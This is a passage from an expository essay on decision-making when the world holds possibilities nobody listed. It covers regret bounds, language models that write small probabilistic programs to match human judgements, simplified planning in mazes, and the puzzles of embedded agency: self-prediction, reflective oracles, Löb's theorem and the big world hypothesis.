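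Small changes make the problem NP-hard, which means that computer scientists know no efficient method for it and most doubt that one exists. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the set of all mixtures of a finite list) while the options still form a ball, if the options form a general shape with flat faces, or if the equations become slightly more complicated. In these cases, even an agent who knew the true hypothesis would find it hard to work out the best option. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best option is easy once the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. With a short list of separate options, such as the cook's, an older and simpler algorithm is enough.

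Of all these extensions, partial hypotheses protect best against events nobody has listed. A power cut or a change of farmer doesn't refute a hypothesis that covers neither. But as with AIXI, someone still has to specify the outcomes and their value. If the outcomes record only eggs and omelets, the decision-maker's regret could stay at zero even if a guest fell ill every night.

### Doing as well as one's rivals

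An agent can also assume nothing about the world and aim only to do nearly as well as the best of a chosen set of strategies. Its regret is the difference between its total reward and what the best of those strategies would have earned on the same sequence of events.

Suppose the cook's three strategies are always using the bowl, always using the saucer and always throwing the sixth egg away. She starts by giving them equal weight. Each morning she picks one at random in proportion to its weight, and afterwards she increases the weights of the strategies that would have done well that day. If there are N strategies and rewards vary by at most C, a standard theorem says that a suitable rule of this kind keeps her expected regret over T days below

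$$C\sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{2}}$$

With three strategies and a range of 6, this comes to about 141 over 1,000 breakfasts, or 0.14 per breakfast, and the average falls the longer she plans to continue. The guarantee holds for any sequence of eggs, including one chosen by a supplier who knows her method.

The cook can apply this rule only if she finds out each day how every strategy would have done, and she can't find that out if she throws an egg away unopened. Kosoy and Pathak note that when an agent sees only the result of its own choice, the guaranteed limit on its regret grows with the square root of the number of strategies, so the limit is a thousand times higher for a million strategies than for one. Guarantees are often impossible with infinitely many strategies, and usually impossible when acts have lasting effects, such as putting a guest in hospital.

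Making no assumptions about the world may not prepare the cook for the unforeseen, because she is guaranteed only to do about as well as the best of her three strategies. All three serve eggs, so even the best one is bad if a guest is allergic.

One remedy is to enlarge the set of rival hypotheses. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), by Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer, does this for agents with limited computing power that face one decision after another. Some of the decisions may be bets on distant digits of π, which are fixed but which the agent has no time to compute. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward for taking it, and the set consists of all hypotheses that a computer can evaluate efficiently. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get from its own choice, the agent must keep testing it, and may reject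 it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of those promised. The agent must also not overestimate its own rewards in the long run. One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction in which hypotheses bid for control of each decision and receive the reward that follows.

This set of rivals is so large that it includes strategies nobody has thought of. One of them recommends rice whenever someone mentions an allergy, and promises a reward of 4. But the options for each decision are listed in advance, so the strategy can recommend rice only if rice is already among them. The agent also expects 5.3 from the saucer, so she has no reason to test a strategy that promises 4. She would have to serve omelets to allergic guests until her expectations for such evenings fell below 4, whereas the cook put the egg down as soon as she heard about the allergy.

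## The view that people and machines can build a small model for each situation

Every proposal in the previous section is meant to keep one model in use while new possibilities turn up. Another option is to have no lasting model. When the cook hears about the allergy, she can stop thinking about whether the egg is rotten and start thinking about who might fall ill. The new question takes a different small model, and she can forget both models after dinner.

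Tyler Brooke-Wilson proposed in his 2023 doctoral dissertation that people generally think by building a small model for each situation. With Wong and colleagues, he has since turned the idea into a working computer program. Cognitive scientists already had good evidence for the small models. Bayesian models predict people's judgements about how objects will move, what caused an event and what another person wants. But each of these models covers only the subject it was designed for. A model of tug-of-war, for example, has no variable for traffic, whereas people can switch from thinking about one to the other unaided.

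### From everything one knows to a few variables

Let A be the answer to a question, τ the situation as someone describes it, and K everything the person knows. An ideal Bayesian would use all of K. Wong and colleagues propose that people instead pick out a relevant part of it, K′, and use that part to build an ad hoc model M:

$$P(A \mid \tau, K) \approx P(A \mid \tau, K') \approx P(A \mid M)$$

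The first step saves a lot of work, because thirty yes-or-no facts can combine in about a billion ways, while five can combine in only 32. The second step turns what is left into something definite enough to calculate with.

Neither approximation has a limit on its error. If the cook's K′ leaves out what she knows about allergies, the first approximation is badly wrong, and her later calculations won't reveal the error. In principle, a person compares several candidate models and keeps the one with the highest score, which might weigh accuracy against the effort of calculating. This defines a good small model, but someone still has to come up with the candidates.

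### Kay's shoulder

The program uses a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, for this job. The calculations run in WebPPL, a programming language whose programs make random draws. Each run of a WebPPL program simulates one course of events, and many runs together give probabilities.

One test case describes a tug-of-war tournament in which a team's success depends on its athletes' strength and effort. The description lists who beat whom, then adds that Kay beat Avery in the first match but pulled a shoulder muscle, which limited how hard Kay could pull from then on. The questions are about how strong certain athletes are, how hard they tried in a particular match, and who would win a new match.

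The language model first parses the text by translating each sentence into a line of code. The sentence about Kay becomes a condition that, in match 1, Kay pulled a muscle and beat Avery. "Pulled a muscle" is only a placeholder, because the program doesn't define it yet.

Next, the language model writes down relevant background knowledge in ordinary English. In this case it wrote that pulled muscles are rare, that they weaken an athlete in later matches, and that stronger athletes are probably more likely to make an extra effort. The text had not mentioned that pulled muscles are rare or that strength and effort might be linked. The language model also lists which variables depend on which. How hard an athlete pulls depends on strength, effort and any earlier injury, how hard a team pulls depends on how hard its members pull, and the result depends on how hard both teams pull. It produces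 eight versions of the description and the list, scores them, and keeps the best.

It then writes the program. In the one for Kay, every athlete has a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match, and an injured athlete pulls at 70% of normal strength:

$$\text{pull} = \text{strength} \times \text{effort} \times \begin{cases} 0.7 & \text{after an injury} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose Kay's strength is 60 and Avery's is 50, and both make 80% of their full effort. Kay pulls 48 when healthy and Avery pulls 40. An injury reduces Kay's pull to 70% of that, or 33.6, so Avery should win a rematch if Kay is injured. The language model supplied the 5% and 70% figures, which nobody had measured.

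The last stage is inference. The computer runs the program repeatedly, discards every run that contradicts the text, and calculates the answers from the remaining runs. This method is accurate, but it is slow when the text describes something rare. If Kay beats Avery in half of the runs and pulls a muscle in 5% of them, the computer keeps only about one run in 40, so it needs about 20,000 runs to get 500 usable ones.

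The system handled the injury without a rule for awareness growth. Karni and Vierø would extend the old model to include injuries, whereas this system writes a new program that includes them from the start. It can therefore use general knowledge that the old probabilities don't contain, and Mahtani's examples of the coin and the flat seemed to show that such knowledge is needed.

A drawback is that separate models need not agree with each other. A person might think Kay has an 80% chance of beating Avery in one model and a 60% chance in another, having learned nothing about either athlete in between. Wong and colleagues claim only that people are coherent locally, within one model. Someone who bet according to both models could be open to a Dutch book. This counts against the method as a theory of how people should reason, but much less as a theory of how they actually reason.

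### The Model Olympics

To test the system, Wong and colleagues wrote vignettes about three sports. Tug-of-war had featured in earlier studies. Canoe racing had almost the same structure, but the language model could not have seen it in those studies. The third sport, biathlon, combined strength with shooting accuracy.

| Experiment | What the text supplied | Vignettes | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
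| 1 | the variables and how they interact | 18 | 78 |
| 2 | the names of the main variables | 18 | 80 |
| 3 | the same as in 2, and a new detail written by someone else | 9 | 20 |

In the third experiment, 20 other people acted as sports commentators. They had to add a detail that would change their own prediction about an upcoming match, and they suggested injuries, energy drinks, lack of sleep and inexperience.

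Each vignette had eight questions. Judges answered each one with five clicks on a scale, so that someone torn between two answers could click on both. The system answered as ten simulated participants, each with its own program. The same language model also answered without writing a program, either directly or after reasoning in words (chain of thought).

Wong and colleagues compared models' answers with people's in two ways. R² measures how well a model's average answers track people's average answers, with 1 as a perfect score. The Wasserstein distance compares whole distributions by measuring how far the answers in one would have to move to match the other. Suppose half of the judges rate an athlete between 20 and 30 and the other half between 60 and 70, while a model puts every answer between 40 and 50. The averages are about the same, but every answer has to move by 20 points because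 the model doesn't reproduce the disagreement between the judges.

In all three experiments, the R² between the system's answers and people's generally fell within the range found between two halves of the judges. The system's Wasserstein distance from people was also about the same as the distance between two groups of people. The language model's answers with and without chain of thought were in many cases closer to each other than to people's. The language model alone matched people less well than the system did, and the gap was larger in canoe racing than in tug-of-war and largest in the third experiment. Wong and colleagues report the same advantage for the system in a NeurIPS version of the paper, where they also test reduced forms of the system.

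A likely reason is that the language model overreacted to surprises. In one canoe vignette, a racer kept winning against teams that included a second racer, and then lost once. People still judged the second racer to be weaker than average. The language model on its own judged the second racer to be particularly strong and predicted a win in the next race. Suppose the faster team wins 90% of races, and each team is equally likely at the start to be the faster one. Four wins make the odds 9⁴, or 6,561 to one, in favour of the winner, and a single loss only lowers them to 729 to one. An explicit program calculates these odds automatically, while a language model answering in words may give too much weight to the most striking sentence.

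The researchers had also written a model of each sport by hand. In the first two experiments, the answers from these models were also generally closer to people's than the language model's were. The hand-written models could not be used in the third experiment because they had variables for strength and effort but none for a shoulder, so a sentence about a pulled muscle gave Bayes' rule nothing to update. An expert could have written a new model for each comment, which would have shown how far the language model's programs fall short of an expert's. The experiment shows only that the programs were good enough to produce judgements resembling those of ordinary people.

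### How open the world was

The third experiment is the closest to the cook's situation, but it made the task easier. The commentators produced 81 comments, and Wong and colleagues kept nine. They dropped comments from people whose own predictions had not moved in the intended direction, and they chose comments about a single athlete over general ones such as rain. Each remaining comment therefore stated outright a detail that its author considered relevant. In the cook's terms, the experiment tested whether the system could work out the consequences of an allergy that somebody mentions, but not whether it would ask about allergies unprompted or ignore an irrelevant detail such as a guest's new shoes.

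Before the system wrote a program for one sport, the researchers also showed it finished programs for the other two, which had much the same structure. It was good at rearranging the parts of these programs but struggled to invent parts that none of them contained. It could not handle comments such as "Kai was fast until he rolled his ankle in match 4" until the researchers added an example with events in order of time, which let it distinguish before, during and after. Without such an example it could not have placed Kay's injury before the second match, so a person had supplied one of the ideas the experiment needed. The language model on its own received only the instructions and the vignette, which makes its poorer results harder to interpret.

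Llama-3.1-70B is also more than two years old, and the experiments included no reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Wong and colleagues expect such models to do better on their own, but also to write better programs. It is unclear which effect is larger, so the advantage of explicit programs could shrink or disappear.

The human answers were noisy too, and two halves of the judges agreed only within wide margins. Matching people as well as they match each other is therefore a less demanding standard than it sounds. The system was also too uniform. Its answers barely changed between the first two experiments, while people's answers about canoe racing changed once they had to fill in the background themselves. People apparently had different ideas about how strength and effort combine, and the system kept producing the same one. Within each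 question, its answers were smoother and less definite than people's.

These comparisons can't show that anyone was right, because the athletes are fictional and there is no true figure for Kay's strength. The experiments also didn't require anyone to choose an action. The programs contain no acts or utilities, so they are only part of a model of a decision like the cook's, which also required her to think of rice and to care about her guest.

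### What people leave out of a maze

*People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments that do involve acting. They tested whether people plan with a reduced version of what is in front of them. In the first experiment, 161 people each moved a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated on an eight-point scale how aware they had been of each obstacle.

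The theory treats a simplified maze, c, as a choice of which obstacles to think about. Its value is

$$V(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where π_c is the best plan for the simplified maze, U(π_c) is how well that plan works in the real one, and |c| is the number of obstacles included. Each step through the maze costs 1. If knowing about an obstacle saves four steps, including it is worth 3, and if it saves none, including it costs 1. A person who ignores an obstacle may compute a route that looks excellent and then walk into it, so it matters that the formula scores the plan in the real maze.

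The theory predicted fairly well which obstacles people noticed. Ho and colleagues divided the 84 obstacles by whether the theory predicted that people would include them, and dividing them by people's awareness ratings gave a similar split. The association was very unlikely to be due to chance (χ² = 23.0).

To check whether people simply remember whatever lies near their path, Ho and colleagues designed mazes in which some obstacles were far from the best route but still affected which route was best. In one version, 78 people had to say which of two places had held an obstacle, and the theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. Two control groups saw the same layouts without planning. One, of 88 people, did an unrelated task, and the other, of 80, followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's route. What these groups remembered did not fully account for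 what the planners remembered. The theory also remained a significant predictor on all nine measures when tested alongside ten rival explanations.

This is much better evidence about people than the sports vignettes, because it tests what they had in mind as well as their final answers. But it concerns a small world, in which people could see or uncover every obstacle in a maze, and each maze had a fixed goal and the same few possible moves. They were leaving things out of a complete list, unlike the cook, whose list was incomplete.

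The theory also doesn't explain how people find a good simplification. With seven obstacles there are 2⁷ = 128 possible simplifications, and the researchers' computer tried them all. A person who did that would do far more work than someone who planned with the whole maze. Ho and colleagues say their procedure is not meant to describe what happens in people's heads.

Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, offer a less demanding method. Their model starts simulating what will happen with very little of the scene represented. The simulation guides where the model looks next, and the model adds an object only when that search finds one worth including. A cook who imagines carrying the bowl to the stove would look at the floor between them, see the open dishwasher door, and add it to her plan without ever considering the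 curtains. The model makes useful predictions although it represents only a small part of the scene.

This partly answers Fodor's question about where people stop, since a search that follows the plan has a natural beginning and end. It works best when the relevant facts are visible. The cook can't see an allergy by looking around her kitchen, so she would need to search her memory in the same way. In the program that wrote Kay's model, the language model does this step.

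### Other programs that write models

Several other groups have used language models to write small models, though none of the following studies repeats the Model Olympics. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) comes closest to an independent test of the idea. Its model alternates between forming hypotheses, written partly in English and partly in code, and gathering new evidence. Across a range of problems, it fits people's behaviour better than the specialised models designed for each experiment. Language models alone again fail to reproduce that behaviour. The method assumes that each hypothesis has a clear definition in English. An allergy would meet this condition, but an idea that nobody has words for yet might not.

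In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025), a language model is given a record of how someone behaves and generates many short programs that could explain it. The preference for short programs comes from Solomonoff, whose theory had no practical way to find the right program. A language model can generate plausible programs in seconds because it was trained on what people usually write. This method lacks Solomonoff's guarantee, since the model may never generate the right program.

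A model that resembles people should also make their mistakes. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce people's wrong answers to 723 of François Chollet's grid puzzles with programs written by a language model. The language model produced 93,855 programs, and the researchers kept 8,246 different ones that reproduced a wrong answer, allowing up to two cells to differ in grids of ten or more cells. Many errors therefore look like the careful application of a wrong rule. But the language model wrote each program to fit an answer already given, so the program may not be the one the person used. A better test would be whether it predicts that person's next mistake.

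*RefineStat* (2025) reports that language models asked directly for statistical programs often write unreliable ones. Its method allows only valid probability distributions with sensible settings, and rewrites the assumptions when a program fails standard diagnostic tests. This is a higher standard than that of the system in the Model Olympics, which accepted the first program that ran and returned answers. But a program about dinner that leaves out the allergy could still pass all of these tests.

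### Whether this is a formal solution

Fodor and Dreyfus doubted that computation could pick out what is relevant. A language model is a computation, and in the sports vignettes it picked out roughly the same things as people did. If "formal" means only that a computer can carry out the method, this is a formal solution for a narrow range of problems, and probably for a wider range with newer models.

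Decision theorists usually want more than that. Savage's axioms are supposed to give a person a reason to accept the result of the calculation. In the new system, only the last stage has that kind of support. Bayes' rule justifies the program's answers given its assumptions, but no theorem justifies giving an injury a 5% chance or including injuries at all. Savage left these choices to judgement and experience. In the new system, they are made by a language model that learned from the writing of people who had both. This is useful, but it doesn't explain what good judgement consists of.

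One can try to bring this part under the theory too. Domke, in *Large Language Bayes*, treats the language model as a probability distribution over formal models. If t is the informal description of a problem, x the data and z the unknown quantity, then

$$P(z \mid x, t) = \sum_m P(m \mid x, t)\,P(z \mid x, m), \qquad P(m \mid x, t) \propto P(m \mid t)\,P(x \mid m)$$

where P(m|t) is the probability that the language model writes model m. Suppose it leaves injuries out of the tug-of-war program 80% of the time and includes them 20% of the time. If the match results are four times as probable under the programs with injuries, both kinds end up with equal weight. The choice of model has become an ordinary Bayesian calculation, and the formula resembles Solomonoff's, with the language model's habits in place of program length.

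This improves on trusting a single program, but it leaves the difficulty of justifying P(m|t). Gilboa and colleagues would ask what justifies those probabilities, and the only answer is that they come from a language model's training. A computer also cannot add up every possible model, so Domke generates many, does approximate calculations in each, and takes a weighted average. If a language model includes the allergy in 1% of the programs it writes, there is only a 63% chance that any of a hundred programs will include it.

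Checking a decision model line by line can show whether each line is correct, but not whether a line is missing. The cook's original table would have passed such a check despite the omission. This weakens an argument a defender could make, that a model's origin doesn't matter because people can check the model, just as mathematicians check a proof without asking where it came from.

One can check how well people do when they act on such models, which is how Ho and colleagues score a simplified maze. If a system wrote models for thousands of dinners and the guests stayed well, that record would be a good reason to trust it. Binmore accepts the same kind of reason from statisticians who reuse a prior that has worked before. The record would be a weaker reason to trust the system if something happened that had no parallel in those dinners.

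## What an agent cannot model because it is part of the world

Almost every model so far leaves out the person who uses it. The omelet table has columns for the egg but none for the cook's memory, her haste or the time she spends on the calculation. But the cook is part of the world she is reasoning about, so she would also have to predict her own decisions.

AIXI is outside the world it models, like the video-game player Demski and Garrabrant describe, while every real person or machine is inside. Three arguments start from this difference. They are easy to confuse, but they rule out different things. The first is about how much of the world an agent can store, the second about predictions that change what they predict, and the third about whether a small agent can ever finish learning.

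### Too little memory

An agent with n bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states, so it can tell apart at most 2ⁿ states of the world. Suppose a cook has ten bits of memory and a dozen eggs, each either good or rotten. There are 4,096 possible combinations of good and rotten eggs, but her memory has only 1,024 states. On average, four combinations leave her with the same memory, and she can't act differently in those four cases.

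The cook is also part of the world, which makes this worse because a complete model would have to describe her too. As Demski and Garrabrant put it, "An agent can't fit inside its own head." An exact record of the cook's own memory would use all ten bits and leave none for the eggs.

The arithmetic is correct, but it rules out less than it seems to. The cook doesn't need to distinguish between combinations of good and rotten eggs that call for the same act. The count also includes every such combination, and some may be impossible. If the eggs all come from one box and are either all good or all rotten, a single bit describes the dozen. The memory a model needs depends on the world's regularity as well as its size, and a very large world can be very regular.

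### A short law for a vast world

The mathematician John Conway published the Game of Life in 1970. It takes place on an infinite grid of cells, each either live or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead. Those rules determine everything that happens on the grid. They are also enough to build a working computer out of live and dead cells, so in principle the grid could contain an agent.

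*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) uses the Game of Life as an example of a world larger than any agent inside it. But the game is also a counterexample to the simplest version of the argument from size, because an agent on the grid could easily store the exact law of its world. Demski and Garrabrant accept this point. They say an agent smaller than its world might know the true physics, and even the initial conditions, but still be able to work out the consequences only very roughly.

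An agent that knows the law usually doesn't know the starting state. To predict a cell one step ahead, it has to know the state of nine cells, the cell itself and its eight neighbours. Two steps ahead takes 25 cells, and k steps ahead takes (2k + 1)². For a thousand steps that is about four million cells, most of them far from anything the agent can observe. The grid might have started from one small pattern that is easy to describe, but an agent that comes into existence later has to infer this from its surroundings.

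The agent also lacks the computing power to make the prediction. If it applies the rules to each cell in turn, it needs about 1.3 billion updates to work out the state of that one cell a thousand steps ahead. The agent's thinking consists of cells changing on the same grid, and Lewandowski and colleagues point out that one step of the agent may take several steps of the world. If each update takes a thousand steps of the world, the agent finishes its prediction more than a trillion steps after the event. There can't be a shortcut that works for every pattern, because some patterns are computers, and Turing proved that no general procedure can determine what a computer will eventually do.

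Some patterns, however, can be predicted without simulating the grid. A glider is a group of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal, so after 4,000 steps it will have moved 1,000 cells. An agent that thinks about gliders has what Demski and Garrabrant call a high-level model, as people do when they think about tables and chairs instead of atoms. The cook's "good egg" is an idea of this kind. The prediction about the glider is exact as long as nothing hits it, but an agent that keeps track only of the glider won't know whether something is about to.

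The argument from size therefore supports Savage's view that a person has to work with a small part of the world. But the agent's hypothesis class could still contain the truth, since the true law may be short enough to include.

Including the true law may not help much, though. If an agent can't work out what the law implies about its next observation, it can't use Bayes' rule to raise the law's probability after a correct prediction. Demski and Garrabrant call this uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs "logical uncertainty". Standard Bayesian theory can't represent it, because the theory assumes that a person already knows all the consequences of her beliefs.

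One remedy is to assign probabilities to unproved statements and revise them as proofs come in. But Gödel's theorem implies that no computable set of probabilities can fit all the consequences of a sufficiently rich theory, and Demski and Garrabrant report that beliefs revised in this way swing wildly instead of settling down. Logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and others published in 2016, meets a weaker standard. It protects the agent only against bets whose flaws someone could find with a quick calculation. Demski and Garrabrant add that human mathematicians don't seem to have special difficulty judging what they can't yet prove. This favours people, but it is a passing observation that doesn't explain how mathematicians make these judgements.

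### Predictions that defeat themselves

More memory and faster computers would help with everything in the previous section, but not with the mapmaker's problem in another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples. The mapmaker has to draw the final route of a road that is still under construction. The builders will look at the map and then build a different route, so any map will be wrong. The egg supplier did the same thing to the cook by running the cook's program before packing each egg.

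People have the same limitation. If a cook writes down which of two desserts a guest will choose, and the guest reads the note and takes the other, the cook's prediction will be wrong however well she knows him.

This argument applies to definite predictions and to anything that reacts abruptly to a forecast, but many things react more gradually. Suppose a newspaper prints the probability p that a café will be full on Saturday, and some readers stay away when p is high, so the actual probability is 0.9 − 0.5p. A forecast of 60% is then exactly right, even though it affects the outcome, because 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. No forecast can be right about the supplier, because he makes the true probability of a rotten egg either 0 or 1, whichever is further from the forecast.

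### Players who model one another

The difficulty becomes more common when several agents are learning about each other, because each is part of the world that the others are trying to predict. In the game of matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose each believes that the other always shows the same side, but doesn't know which. Ann's best plan is then to copy what Ben showed last, and Ben's is to show the opposite of what Ann showed last. Neither plan is to always show the same side, so each player's hypothesis class leaves out what the other is actually doing. If both start with heads, each has seen the other change sides by the third round. This rules out every hypothesis they had, so Bayes' rule can no longer be applied.

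Adding the missing plan doesn't solve the problem. If Ben adds the hypothesis that Ann copies his last move, his best reply is to change sides every time, which Ann has not considered. If she adds that, her own plan changes again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the general form of this loop. The players need a class of strategies that contains the best replies to every mixture of strategies in the class. Game theorists call finding such a class the grain-of-truth problem, after a condition that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer introduced in 1993. The condition is a version of realizability, an assumption that is at worst false in ordinary learning problems but can also contradict itself here.

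A few small classes of strategies do work. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, give an example from a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy in the class cooperates until a chosen round or until someone defects, whichever comes first, and defects from then on. A player who expects the other to defect in round 20 does best to defect in round 19, which is also a strategy in the class. But the players have to know the game in advance, and they can't consider any strategy outside this narrow class. The class of all possible strategies leaves nothing out, but it is too large for any prior to give every member a positive probability.

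Wyeth and colleagues' solution uses a reflective oracle, which is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Suppose a program T outputs either heads or tails, and q is the probability that it outputs heads. One can ask the oracle whether q is greater than some number p:

$$O(T,p)=\begin{cases}\text{yes} & \text{if } p<q\\ \text{no} & \text{if } p>q\\ \text{yes or no at random} & \text{if } p=q\end{cases}$$

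Allowing the oracle to answer at random in the last case avoids the contradiction. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting heads is greater than one half, then outputs tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. (A program can refer to itself because there is a standard method for writing one that contains its own text.) If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output tails, so the answer would be false. If it always answered no, the program would always output heads, and that answer would be false too. But if the oracle answers yes with probability one half, the program outputs heads with probability exactly one half, which is the case in which the oracle may answer at random.

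An agent can estimate any program's probability of heads by asking the oracle whether it is above or below the midpoint of a range, then halving the range and asking again. Ten questions narrow it to within about a thousandth. Ann can therefore work out how likely Ben is to show heads even if Ben is using the oracle to work out the same thing about her. The oracle doesn't help the mapmaker, because randomness can keep a probability from being wrong but can't do the same for a single route that the mapmaker has to commit to and the builders can see before they start.

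Wyeth and colleagues use this device to construct a class that contains every computable strategy and also the best strategies for players who are uncertain which strategies in the class the others are using. They prove that when players use a form of Thompson sampling in any computable game, the probability that a player could gain more than a given margin by changing strategy tends to zero, however small the margin. This holds even if none of the players knows the rules at the start.

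This answers the argument from self-reference by showing that a formal model can contain agents who are modelling it in return. However, no computer can run it. A program can produce a series of approximations that eventually settles on a suitable oracle, but nobody can tell at any stage how close the latest one is. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, an earlier version of the work, describes the solution as "purely theoretical". Any approximation that someone runs is an ordinary program, so a supplier with a copy can defeat it as before.

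### AIXI inside its own world

AIXI considers only computable worlds, but no computer can do what AIXI does, so none of those worlds contains AIXI. If Ann and Ben were both AIXI, neither would consider any world that contains the other. The class therefore leaves out every world in which a similar agent plays a part, although it seemed to cover everything.

The simplest repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions in the same way as everything else. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) note that people usually assume this would fail, but nobody seems to have proved it. They study a version called joint AIXI, which treats its actions and observations as one long string and looks for programs that could have printed all of it. They test it in a very simple world that a person would figure out in a minute, where the agent presses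 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it pressed.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of presses, the predictor never becomes reliably certain that the next reward will match the press, even though every reward so far has matched. This failure is surprising but narrow. No program could produce such a sequence, and the proof treats the presses as chosen by an adversary. Joint AIXI would choose its own presses, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether it would ever choose such a sequence. The failure also depends on a technicality in Solomonoff's method, where the votes for 0 and 1 may not add up to 1. Rescaling the votes to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn any world without chance, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to worlds with chance, but the question is open.

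The result is therefore much weaker than the common claim that AIXI can't cope with being part of its world. Wyeth and Hutter favour the version of AIXI that uses a reflective oracle, in which the agent belongs to its own hypothesis class. They say its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power. A more radical proposal treats the agent as only a collection of bits in the world's memory. They doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little.

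Meulemans and colleagues develop self-prediction further by making each hypothesis a complete universe that includes the agent. They say they can construct a universal predictor that reasons consistently about universes containing other agents with the same predictor. If the true universe is among the hypotheses, the agent's predictions, including those about itself, converge to the truth.

An agent like this can treat its own choice as evidence about others. Suppose two copies of a program play the prisoner's dilemma once. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. If the copies choose alike with probability q, a copy that uses its choice as evidence expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) from defecting. Cooperating is better if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. A player who considers only what its choice causes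 will always defect, since it gets 2 more points by defecting if the other copy cooperates and 1 more if the other copy defects.

Philosophers have argued for decades about which of these players is rational, and the mathematics doesn't settle it. But it does show that the omelet table assumes each state has the same probability whatever the chooser does. This assumption is harmless for an egg because the egg's condition, unlike the choice of a copy of the cook, isn't correlated with what the cook chooses.

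### When the choice is one of the facts

Besides being vague, Savage's largest possible world, in which the true state is the entire history of the universe, includes the chooser's own choice if she is part of the universe. One cell of the decision table would then have to give the outcome of breaking the egg in a history in which she throws it away. Even a mind with unlimited memory could not fill in that cell, so the states in the table must leave out at least the choice the table is for.

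Decision theorists can usually describe everything except the agent's choice. But an agent that reasons about itself may learn what it is going to do, and Demski and Garrabrant show how this can go wrong. Suppose an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note, and cares only about money. If it is already certain that it will take the $10, it assigns zero probability to taking the $5. The standard formula for the expected utility of taking the $5 then requires dividing zero by zero.

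Replacing probabilities with proofs can be even worse. Suppose the agent is a program that searches for a proof about what each choice would earn. If it proves that the $5 note would earn more, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. It might prove "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

Suppose this statement has a proof. The program eventually finds it and takes the $5. The first half of the statement is then true. The second half is also true, because the program doesn't take the $10, and logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. So if the statement has a proof, it is true, and the program can prove this about itself. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that whenever one can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, the statement has a proof. The program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5, as long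 as it searches for long enough. Giving it more time doesn't prevent this mistake, because the program makes it only when it has enough time to find the proof.

Nobody would make the mistake of taking $5 over $10 with real money, but a simple program that compares the two numbers would also avoid it, so this isn't good evidence for human judgement. The mistake comes from a particular way of reasoning about oneself, which people apparently don't use. Demski and Garrabrant ask how real agents manage to take the $10, and they don't claim to have a general answer. Until someone has one, the calculation in a decision table depends on a person first separating the chooser from the world.

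### Whether a small agent can finish learning

Even an agent that avoids these paradoxes may never be able to settle on a good model. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named this idea the big world hypothesis. The hypothesis is that the world is so much bigger than the agent that the agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed solution. If so, it should keep adjusting an approximate solution instead, a process researchers call tracking.

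Suppose 2% of eggs are rotten in winter and 20% in summer, and the cook can remember only one number. If she remembers the yearly average, 11%, she is always wrong by nine percentage points, a squared error of 0.0081 per egg. She can instead move her number a twentieth of the way towards 100% after each rotten egg and a twentieth of the way towards zero after each good one. With 500 eggs a season, her average squared error falls to about 0.003. Her number never settles, but its average squared error is lower than that of any fixed number.

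The opposing view is that good solutions to most real problems are simple enough for a large enough agent to hold. If the cook can store two numbers and look at a calendar, she can learn both rates and then stop learning, with almost no error afterwards. Tracking was a sensible way to cope with having room for only one number, but a little more memory makes it unnecessary.

Which view is right depends on how the agent's memory compares with the shortest good solution, and this varies by problem. Gliders and seasonal eggs have short solutions, but the habits of every guest the cook will ever have probably don't. Language models are a mixed case. Developers generally fix the weights before release, and the models remain useful for months, but they need new text for information about later events.

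*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) turns the hypothesis into two requirements for a simulated world for testing learning agents. Increasing an agent's capacity should never bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite size should never stop learning. These requirements are useful for designing a hard test, but they aren't evidence that the real world meets them.

### An agent scored on how much it learns

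Lewandowski and colleagues try to derive both requirements from the agent's being part of its world, without setting an artificial limit on its size. Their world is any system that can run every possible program and applies the same local rule everywhere, as the Game of Life does. The agent is a finite region of this world with input cells, output cells and an internal state. One rule produces its outputs and another updates its internal state. They prove that such a region is equivalent to an agent that sees only part of its surroundings and acts on them, if everything that reaches its internal state comes through its inputs. Because the region is finite, there are always sequences of behaviour it can't produce.

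They then propose a goal for the agent, which they call interactivity. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints the string x, and K(x | y) the length of the shortest program that prints x when given y. The agent's behaviour is the record of its inputs and outputs, and its interactivity over the next T steps is

$$I_T = K(\text{future}) - K(\text{future} \mid \text{past})$$

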